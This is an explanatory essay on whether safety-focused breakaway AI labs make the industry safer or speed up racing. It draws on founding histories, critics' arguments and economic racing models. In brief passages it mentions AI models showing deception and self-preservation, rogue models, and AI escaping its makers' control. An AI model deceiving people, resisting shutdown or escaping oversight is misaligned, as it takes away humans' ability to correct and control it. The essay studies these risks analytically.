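# Do new safety-focused AI companies make the industry safer or speed up the race?

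## Why people leave AI labs to found safer ones

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence, and several of them exist because their founders thought somebody else was handling the technology too carelessly. A *frontier lab*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A *breakaway lab* is an AI company whose founders left an existing lab, or set out to counter one, and gave safety as a reason. Safety here mostly means preventing very large harms, such as makers losing control of an AI system or a system helping somebody make a biological weapon.

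Founders and critics disagree about whether breakaway labs reduce those dangers. The founders expect a careful competitor to bring the other labs up to its own standard. Critics expect another competitor, even a careful one, to worsen *racing*, in which labs develop AI faster than they would jointly choose because each fears losing to a rival.

### From DeepMind to LawZero

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that he ranked AI first among the risks of the century. Google bought the company in 2014, and by the following year other people wanted to guard against DeepMind itself.

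In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages from Musk's lawsuit and the company's own releases. A month later Altman added that safety "should be a first-class requirement". In November, in an email OpenAI has since published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit, though it later changed its legal form. In its founding announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), OpenAI promised AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as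 is possible safely".

That promise rested on the theory that many AI systems of roughly equal ability would keep any single bad actor in check. A correspondent challenged this theory within weeks, warning Musk in January 2016 that giving the research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, one of the co-founders, replied that OpenAI ought to become less open as it got closer to building AI. The founders had also begun to think like competitors. When Altman heard on launch day that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to his staff, he proposed raising everyone's pay. By February Musk was writing that without the best people in the world they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

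Five years later, in late 2020, OpenAI's own vice president for research, Dario Amodei, resigned with six senior colleagues. They founded Anthropic in early 2021, and seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them. Perrigo reports this in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, in which Amodei attributed the move to trust and shared values among his co-founders. One person who spoke with him at the time told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a less personal reason, which is that safety research has to use the most advanced models and so requires an institution able to work with large models and willing to put safety first. Anthropic's founders gave it an unusual structure to protect that priority, including a trust that chooses some of its directors.

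Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later launched Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their launch statement, they promised a single product, a safe superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability), and a business model that would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to raise capabilities as fast as possible so long as safety stayed ahead, which seems at odds with the view that speed is the problem.

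Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. He pointed to signs of deception and self-preservation in the leading labs' models, and proposed to build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. LawZero is only loosely a breakaway lab, since Bengio came from a university. He shared the other founders' fears but did not conclude that he had to sell rival products. In August 2026, a group of former Google researchers was planning a combined human and machine system to keep AI models from going rogue, according to Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026). The common practice is to use AI to oversee AI.

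### The founders' argument

Altman's email of 2015 and Anthropic's essay of 2023 share most of a single argument. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it, and how.
3. Only a lab at the frontier can do the safety work that matters and influence the other labs.
4. So people who take the danger seriously should run a frontier lab.

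Anthropic based the first premise on a forecast. The computation used for the largest models was growing about tenfold a year, and "scaling laws", which some of its founders had worked out at OpenAI, showed that models improved predictably with more computation. The company said it might prefer a transition spread over centuries but had to prepare for the one it expected. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

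Others who share his alarm reject this. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China, and resume slowly only if the talks fail.

Even if the first premise is right and AI will arrive anyway, a new lab could make it arrive a year or two sooner. Those years matter if safety research needs time. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in 2023, describing a trade-off between speeding up dangerous technology and leaving the most safety-conscious researchers to study systems far behind the frontier. It said that, at the time, it generally did not publish research aimed at making AI more capable.

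The second premise, that careful training, testing and safeguards change the odds of disaster, is the least controversial. Amodei contrasts it with the view that AI development is like a throw of dice, with a fixed chance of disaster. How much these measures change the odds depends on how hard the safety problem is, and Anthropic did not commit to an answer. It described three cases. If existing methods are nearly enough, the stakes of anything the company does are much lower. If the problem is unsolvable, nobody should build very advanced AI, and the company's job is to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. The argument for a careful builder therefore depends almost entirely on the third, intermediate case, where disaster is a real possibility and skilled work can avert it.

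Premise three contains two claims: that safety research needs frontier models, and that a frontier lab can change what its rivals do. In 2023 Anthropic relied mainly on the first. It argued that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers can learn how a method behaves as models grow only by building larger ones. These reasons for having access to frontier models would apply equally to a research institute that sold nothing, provided that somebody gave it the access and the money. Anthropic gave the second claim little attention. In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the essay, Matuschak complained that it did not discuss how the company's actions would affect other labs, why those labs would pay attention to its safety work, or the incentives that would push its founders, funders and staff to accelerate.

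Amodei's answer to the question about rivals is the *race to the top*, the claim that one lab's visible safety practices push rivals to match them. Part of its appeal comes from what happened in 2022, when Anthropic had trained its first chatbot, Claude, but held it back for more testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. Holding Claude back was *unilateral restraint*, which means slowing down or spending more on safety while rivals remain free not to. Perrigo reports that Amodei likened his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. He wanted to remove the dilemma by changing the incentives, and he tried to do so with a *safety framework*, a published policy that specifies which dangerous capabilities trigger which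 safeguards. Anthropic hoped that its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would press competitors into similar commitments and eventually lead to binding rules. By the time of Perrigo's profile, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released similar policies.

Amodei has since described the mechanism in more detail. He says other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, detailed public accounts of risk improve public oversight, and responsible practices attract talented people, which he considers a strong force. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is an interested party's recollection, but it is specific enough to check with the rivals' recruiters. He also concedes that the race to the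 top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. The word "only" in the third premise is therefore stronger than its best-known defender needs. The size of the difference matters a great deal, because if a lab six months behind had most of the influence, it could avoid most of the acceleration.

### The argument against

Criticism of Anthropic from people who share its fears grew much louder in the autumn of 2026. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon quit the company and accused AI firms of rushing recklessly to build self-improving systems that could threaten human survival, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Two attacks that were more systematic followed in November, the week Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

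In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares argues that Anthropic has not behaved as its leaders' own view of the danger would require. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. He notes that Anthropic's founders accept that superintelligent machines have a sizable chance of destroying humanity. Their excuse, as he puts it, is that they cannot stop the development of superintelligence but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. Soares does not claim to know whether that excuse is good enough. But he argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that made building it seem necessary.

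The argument is against treating the founders' first premise as a fixed fact about the world, because a company with Anthropic's money and access to governments helps determine whether the race continues. Someone could accept all of this without believing that Anthropic made things worse by existing, and could still be glad that the company is there. The essay Amodei published less than two weeks later is a partial reply, since it proposed laws to limit the pace of frontier development and listed voluntary first steps by Anthropic. The two men still disagree about how much a company has to risk before it has done everything in its power.

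*The MisAnthropic Statement* argues more bluntly that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. It cites Anthropic's own warning that AI which improves itself could concentrate power and escape human control, and says the company is racing to build it first. It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the statement came out the day before a share offering that raised more than $81 billion, and that it had over 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories agree on little else. They include both campaigners for a worldwide pause and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI built as quickly as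 possible.

The premise about branding bears most directly on breakaway labs in general. A reputation for caution attracts money and talent, and a frontier lab uses much of both to make its models more capable. Amodei's evidence for the race to the top is that people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. The signatories can cite the same recruits as evidence that a reputation for safety helped staff one more contender, and both sides may be right.

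### A counterfactual question

Whether Anthropic's founding made the industry safer is a separate question from whether Anthropic itself is safe. It depends on the company's *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had nobody founded it. Amodei says the aim was to bring the overall risk from AI below what it would have been had the company not existed. A lab can achieve that and still be dangerous, and even the most careful company in the industry can fail to reduce the overall risk if its presence makes the others faster.

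It is hard to know what would have happened without Anthropic. Its fourteen early recruits from OpenAI might have stayed there. They included people who had led the training of GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, and with them OpenAI might have moved faster, more cautiously, or both. Investors would have put their billions somewhere else, quite possibly into another AI company. The order of events doesn't show Anthropic's effect either. Rivals published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which we should expect if they were copying it, but also if governments were pressing all the companies at once.

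In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains that he left Anthropic after nearly two years partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. His reasons involve four effects that need separate evidence because they can work in opposite directions.

The most obvious effect is on speed. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers strong models to learn from, and by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself, though he offers no measurement. He also credits the company with setting important precedents for rivals' safety practices. CA23 (2026), a harsher critic, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* but judges that it has probably made some competitors' practices better than they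 would otherwise have been. That concession is stronger evidence than the company's own word because it comes from a critic. The effects on speed and safety practices are hard to separate in practice because, as Amodei admits, being ahead increases a lab's influence on the others and also accelerates the field.

A breakaway lab may also make it easier or harder to reach a *common rule*, a limit that binds every lab by law or by agreement. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Amodei cites the company's support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, while the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Zarkesh worries more about trust. A lab that justifies its speed by saying its rivals can't be trusted has a standing reason to think badly of them, and he believes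 that Anthropic's attitude to its competitors and to China has hampered cooperation. The founding history gives this some support, since distrust of whoever was leading recurs from Altman's first email onwards.

Finally, the founders' argument assumes that people who were careful at the start will still be careful when they have a lead to lose. Zarkesh describes a company that was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, a change that Amodei defends as necessary flexibility. In Zarkesh's account, none of this required anyone to become cynical. People who are sure that their lab is the one most likely to do good see keeping it ahead as altruistic, which makes each compromise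 that keeps it there easier to justify.

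## What models of racing predict when one more lab enters

No one can observe how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic, but formal models offer a limited substitute. A modeler specifies what each lab wants and what it can do, finds a *Nash equilibrium* (a set of choices in which no lab would gain by changing only its own), then adds a lab and recalculates. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, some of which are crude. Still, economists who started from quite different assumptions have mostly found that an extra competitor makes the race more dangerous.

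### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race that teams win partly by skimping on safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. If it causes a disaster, everybody gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means that a team thinks a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility, since a lab that would go bankrupt if it came second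 has high enmity towards even a friendly competitor.

The simplest version supposes that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. Against that, it was already going to win with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has now added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

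s = µ/(en)

and the probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, that comes to 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 75 percent for four. Halving the enmity brings the figures down to 0, 33 and 50 percent.

Adding teams to the race reduces the harm each team can expect from its own carelessness, but not the reward for edging ahead. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so its carelessness seldom hurts it. Every version of the race is safer when µ is large, meaning that skill counts for more than risk-taking.

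Better information usually raises the risk of disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the risk rises to 67, 75 and 80 percent for two, three and four teams (again with µ and e at 1). When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can even lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ equal to 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and only 1.3 percent with five. In that version, only teams that know they are weak cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and his co-authors thought that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

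*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models safety as a budget decision, which is closer to what real labs face than choosing a safety level between 0 and 1. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of finishing first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a larger part of its share to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. This result assumes that a new firm draws on the existing pool rather than bringing its own money and chips.

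In their model, firms also expect to profit from reaching AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would strike a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the theory of real options, which values the right to wait before investing. It identifies a "suicide region" where actors rush to deploy a technology that they expect to leave them worse off.

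This bears on the founders' argument that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not they do. When the number of firms is above the critical number, each firm reasons this way and is right about its rivals. But by taking part in the race, it also helps make the same reasoning right for all of them.

### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race in months and percentages. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses a share of its computing power for capability research and keeps to it throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest serves customers.

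More research brings a lab's arrival date T forward and changes the *cumulative hazard*, which is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent. Slowing down gives safety knowledge time to build up before the most dangerous models exist, but it also adds months of exposure to models that are already somewhat dangerous. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra knowledge lowers the risk more than the extra exposure raises it, so delay reduces the overall risk.

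Each of N labs then maximises

e^(−industry hazard) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, because a catastrophe anywhere destroys every lab's stake. The second factor discounts late arrival at a monthly rate r. In the bracket, B is what each surviving lab is worth, Π is a prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan's value of κ is 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize.

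To see how hard the labs race, let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took one month longer. A lab that arrives a month early on its own adds V/N to that hazard, since its models account for one Nth of the total. The added risk hangs over all N labs, but the lab counts only the damage to its own stake. What it leaves out is the *hazard externality*, the part of the catastrophe risk added by a lab's speed that falls on others. In return for the extra risk it gains r, because its payoff comes sooner, and κ(N−1)/N × Π/(Π+NB), because its odds of the prize improve. Setting the cost equal to the gain and multiplying by N gives

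V = Nr + κ(N−1)Π/(Π+NB)

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if V is at least that high. A common rule would set one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff. The hurdle would then be just r, because the joint payoff takes in all the hazard and one of the labs wins the prize whatever the speed.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and Π at three times B. With three labs, Nr is 0.75 percent and the contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 3/6, or 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent a month. The total is 5.0 percent with two labs (0.5 plus 4.5) and 10.6 percent with four (1.0 plus 9.6). The last column of the table applies Gan's alternative formula, explained below, to the same inputs.

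| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability | Hurdle if hazard is fixed per lab (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 8.0 |

At a hurdle of 8.3 percent, a lab with two rivals refuses to slow down by a month unless the same delay by every lab would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent. Under a rule common to all labs, they would accept a month's delay to cut that chance by a sixteenth of a percentage point. Fully applied, that rule would cut capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power, lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent.

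In this model, the fourth lab adds less risk than the third because the labs reach the limit of what they can put into research. They reserve 5 percent of their computing power for safety, so that limit is 95 percent. Once they reach it, a fifth lab changes neither the pace nor the risk.

These percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates of real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chose the κ that would make them do so. The three-lab row is an input, so only the other two rows are predictions, and they depend on a κ that nobody has measured. If the contest is half as decisive, the three-lab figure falls from 75 to 49 percent, a bigger change than removing a lab produces. If a full-speed race carries a 25 percent risk instead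 of 75, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the number of labs probably matters less too.

Gan also tried to separate the effect of the prize from that of the hazard externality. Without a speed-dependent prize, three labs would put 0.33 percent of their computing power into research and face a 12 percent risk. If the prize remained but each lab fully counted the hazard its own research adds, they would use 3.1 percent and face a 33 percent risk. An extra lab strengthens both forces, and racing at 50 percent needs both, because a lab that ignores most of the harm it does will accept several times too much risk for a better chance of winning.

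Gan's baseline divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so each lab's models become less dangerous as more labs join. This is a sensible way to isolate incentives, but OpenAI's models did not become safer when Anthropic opened. Gan therefore also considers a version with a fixed hazard per lab. In that version, the hurdle barely changes as labs join, as the last column of the table shows, and it peaks at three labs. A fourth lab can even lead the others to do a little less research, since each now has a smaller chance of the prize.

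Total risk still rises with every lab from one to five in the cases Gan computed, though he does not prove that it must. Some of the increase occurs simply because each lab adds its own risk. If two labs each put half their computing power into research and have a fixed hazard, their combined risk is 60 percent. A third lab working at the same pace raises it to 75 percent, even if nobody reacts to its arrival. In this version, most of the added harm comes from the newcomer's own models, so a lab with unusually safe models could keep it small. In Gan's baseline, the harm comes from how fast its rivals move, which would be harder for the newcomer to prevent.

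### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

A lab can also compromise safety by releasing a system before it has finished testing it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice for two firms over two periods. Both firms exist from the start, and "entry" means an early release, so the model covers how a rival reacts to a lab's products but not the effect of adding another lab. Each firm can release its system in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second. A safe system earns a firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself. If a released system turns out to be unsafe, the firm pays a liability and withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market after its rival releases one too.

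If an untested release loses money on average and private tests are perfect, the two firms would do best jointly by waiting. In one example, a system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, the liability is 1, both periods count equally, and the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Releasing early then loses an expected 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. But the firm that releases first also gains an expected 0.45, the chance that both systems are safe, times whatever share it keeps above half the market.

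If the leader keeps 60 percent of the market, the gain from releasing first is 0.045 and both firms wait. If it keeps 80 percent, the gain is 0.135, more than the expected loss, and each firm releases at once whatever the other does. At 70 percent the gain is 0.09, too little to justify releasing alone. But if the rival releases, the two firms split both the market and the expected loss, which falls to 0.05 each, and releasing becomes the better choice. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both rush, and both firms earn more by waiting (0.225 each against 0.175). Choi and his colleagues call the outcome in which both rush a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

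Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 and the race that followed ChatGPT look somewhat like this middle case, though nobody has fitted the model to them. If that reading is right, a new lab that holds its product back does no harm by existing, but it can't make the others wait, and if it releases early it can start all the others racing.

Firms can also wait longer than would maximize their joint profits. When private tests are poor and the two systems are similar, a rival's release is the best available test of a firm's own system, so each firm wants the other to release first. As the chance of an unsafe system rises, firms in the model go from releasing too early to delaying too long in the hope of learning from each other. When the chance is higher still, neither firm releases early, and that is also best for their joint profits.

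Similarity between the systems therefore encourages waiting if firms can't test well in private, but encourages a rush if they can, because a rival whose system is also likely to be safe is a more serious competitor in the second period. This is quite relevant to breakaway labs, whose founders bring their methods from the company they left.

The waiting result is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. The model assumes that a firm can end the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it, which fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but not an AI system that has escaped its makers' control. If a rival lost control of such a system, nobody would be in a position to learn from the mistake.

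### Unequal labs, shared prizes and better safety work

Most of these results assume labs that are alike or start with the same prospects, but a new lab usually starts behind. In the version of *Racing to the Precipice* where teams know one another's capabilities, a new team's effect depends on how capable it is relative to the others. The leading team always wins and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. If the enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the risk of disaster is 70 percent. A new team that ranks third doesn't change that risk. One that enters 0.1 behind the leader raises it to 90 percent, and one that takes the lead by 0.5 lowers it to 50 percent.

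In that version, a lab that trails well behind the leaders does no harm to the race, which supports the earlier suggestion that such a lab could avoid most of the acceleration. But people may not behave so calmly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, to test whether they responded to the level of risk, their own appetite for risk, or their position in the race. Its main finding is that falling behind pushes people towards the unsafe option. A newcomer could therefore push an established lab towards unsafe development by overtaking it, and could be pushed that way itself by starting late.

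The results depend even more on the assumption of a single large prize. Enmity in Armstrong's model and Π in Gan's both represent what a lab loses by not winning, and that loss is smaller if several labs can prosper at once. Bova and colleagues show the effect of firms agreeing in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. If each firm pledged half of those profits to causes it valued as highly as its own success, the effective enmity would halve. For the three teams that knew nothing of one another's capabilities, with µ and e at 1, the risk would drop from 67 to 33 percent.

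Gan considers a more extreme case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each one's research advances a single shared frontier. The hurdle drops to r, as it does under a common rule, and no longer depends on the number of labs. In practice, labs would publish late and leave things out, so they would still compete for a lead to some extent. But the result suggests that adding labs is harmful because a private lead is valuable, and that a market where leads are short or worth little could safely have more labs.

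Only Gan's model fixes safety effort, and this hides an unrealistic result of its assumption that labs earn nothing from serving customers. If the labs could choose, they would move all the customers' computing power into safety research, which real labs don't do. When Gan instead raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk with three labs falls from 75 to about 54 percent. The risk would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the lower danger by raising research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power.

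In the other two racing models, labs do choose their own safety effort, but all of it slows them down. Some safety work probably makes a product more reliable and so easier to sell. A new competitor might push rivals to do more of that kind of work, a possibility these models leave out.

Another limitation is that the labs in Armstrong's, Bueno de Mesquita's and Gan's models choose once and never react to what they see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk depends on how far the leading firm has run ahead of safety. The firms may race, or they may pace themselves, with the leader pausing until safety or its rival catches up. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and when the danger is high only pacing is.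 Each firm stops without any law or agreement, because a disaster would end its own profits and because it can see that the other has stopped too.

Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is more relevant to the number of labs. In its model, stopping is permanent, and the risk ends once every firm has stopped. If firms immediately see when another stops, and all know that all are rational, then in every equilibrium they stop at a limited level of technology. The main model has two firms, but the argument extends to any number, so adding a lab doesn't change this result. A firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will notice. Each of those firms knows the same about the ones left after it, and the last firm running also prefers to stop.

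If firms learn of a rival's stop only after a long delay, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, and it becomes the only one if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that pacing gets harder when labs can hide their most capable models for a while. Fudenberg and Koh don't work out the effect of an extra firm under these conditions, but the others would have one more company to watch and trust before they were willing to stop.

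## What changes when the new lab is more careful than its rivals

In most of these models, every lab has the same motives, so a new lab does harm just by adding a competitor. Founders of breakaway labs would object that their labs are different. Modelers can represent that difference as a choice to develop more slowly than rivals, a weaker desire to win, or a belief that the lab's own systems are safer, and the results depend a good deal on which is used.

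Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mainly found that more firms make the race riskier, but their work also offers the most encouraging result for careful newcomers. In their model, if a firm convincingly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, because a firm facing a slower competitor gives up less by shifting money from speed to safety, as UChicago Harris explains. The race becomes safer, and every firm can end up better off, including the one that slowed first.

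A lab's promise of caution can slow its rivals only if they believe it. Once they slowed down, the lab could improve its chances by breaking the promise, and rivals who expect that have no reason to slow down in the first place. To influence them, the lab has to give up the ability to change its mind, or at least make a change of mind damaging to itself and easy to see. Anthropic's old commitment to pause under certain conditions was a promise of roughly this kind, but the company remained free to drop it and later did so.

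The same economists find that a government project designed for safety rather than speed could offer a safer route to AGI and make private labs more cautious. Rivals might believe a government more readily than a start-up, because a government has no investors to repay by winning the race. But both results hold only "in some environments", and the economists don't estimate how much rivals would slow down.

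### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan quantifies this. He starts with three labs that each devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability research. He holds one at a lower share, lets the other two adjust, and compares the outcome with the outcome under a common rule that imposes the lower share on all three.

| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one careful lab | Catastrophe probability, common rule | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
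|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the careful lab almost stops. Its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Most of that drop comes from the careful lab's own models. Gan's formula gives a risk of about 61 percent if the rivals stay at 50 percent, so their cut accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

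The rivals respond weakly because the careful lab's withdrawal has two opposing effects on them. Each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to nearly a half, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But a month's lead also matters more in a close contest between two labs than in a contest among three, which gives each rival more reason to speed up. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is slightly larger, and the hurdle for accepting another month of delay drops from 8.3 to about 7.5 percent.

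Caution doesn't always win. For a small slowdown by one of N labs, Gan shows that the others slow down too only if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize and B is what each surviving lab is worth without it. With three labs, the prize has to be worth more than three times B. Gan sets it at exactly three times, so his rivals don't react at all to a very small slowdown. With four labs the prize has to be worth more than eight times B, and if it is worth less, a little restraint by one lab makes the others go faster. A large prize, which makes racing worse in general, therefore makes rivals more likely to follow a careful lab's example.

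### Replacing a racer or joining the race

Gan's experiment turns a racing lab into a careful one, but a breakaway lab usually starts as an extra company, while the lab its founders left carries on without them. Gan doesn't compare replacing a racing lab with adding a careful one. The comparison in the table below is inferred from his figures, and the 56 percent in its last row is calculated from his formula for labs that each have a fixed hazard.

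| Labs if nobody founds the careful one | Risk without it | Risk with a careful lab at 0.06% research | Risk with a careful lab at 10% research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs, so it replaces one | 75% | 57% | 68% |
| Two racing labs, total hazard fixed | 53% | 57% | 68% |
| Two racing labs, hazard fixed per lab | 56% | 57% | 68% |

A careful lab that replaces a racer cuts the risk from 75 to 57 percent. If it joins two racers instead, the risk rises from 53 to 57 percent, even though the new lab does almost no capability research.

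Much of that rise comes from Gan's baseline assumption that the labs share a fixed total hazard. When a third lab arrives, each racer's models account for a third of the danger instead of half, so the racers ignore more of the harm they do and raise their research from 11 to 35 percent. If each lab's own hazard is fixed, the racers' research stays at about 35 percent with or without the newcomer, which adds only about one percentage point of risk from its own models. On this more natural assumption, an extremely careful lab is nearly harmless, but it doesn't make the industry safer either.

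The value of founding such a lab depends on the chance that a racer would otherwise have taken its place. Under the baseline, a lab that almost stops lowers the expected risk if that chance is above about 18 percent, or about 5 percent with a fixed hazard per lab. For a lab that does 10 percent research, the threshold is 63 to 68 percent. Anthropic's founders could argue, plausibly, that its investors would otherwise have funded another contender, but no real frontier lab is as slow as either of these hypothetical ones. Zarkesh complains that Anthropic itself pushes the frontier.

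Gan's careful lab is also unlike the one that founders of such labs have in mind, because it differs from its rivals only in speed, and nothing it learns about safety reaches them. If a third lab instead races as hard as anyone but persuades all three to double their safety share from 5 to 10 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 67.5 percent, although they also raise research to 59 percent. To make up for its own arrival in this model, the newcomer has to persuade the labs to raise the safety share about fivefold, to about 25 percent, which brings the risk down to roughly where it would have been with two labs and no persuasion.

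### If the most reckless lab sets the risk

Gan adds up the dangers from all the labs, so one lab's caution always reduces the total. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, instead assumes that the technology becomes catastrophic beyond some unknown level of freedom or power, which is the same for every lab. The risk then depends only on the lab with the loosest restrictions. His historical example is the fear in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If that had been possible, adding a second, smaller bomb programme would not have reduced the risk from the larger one.

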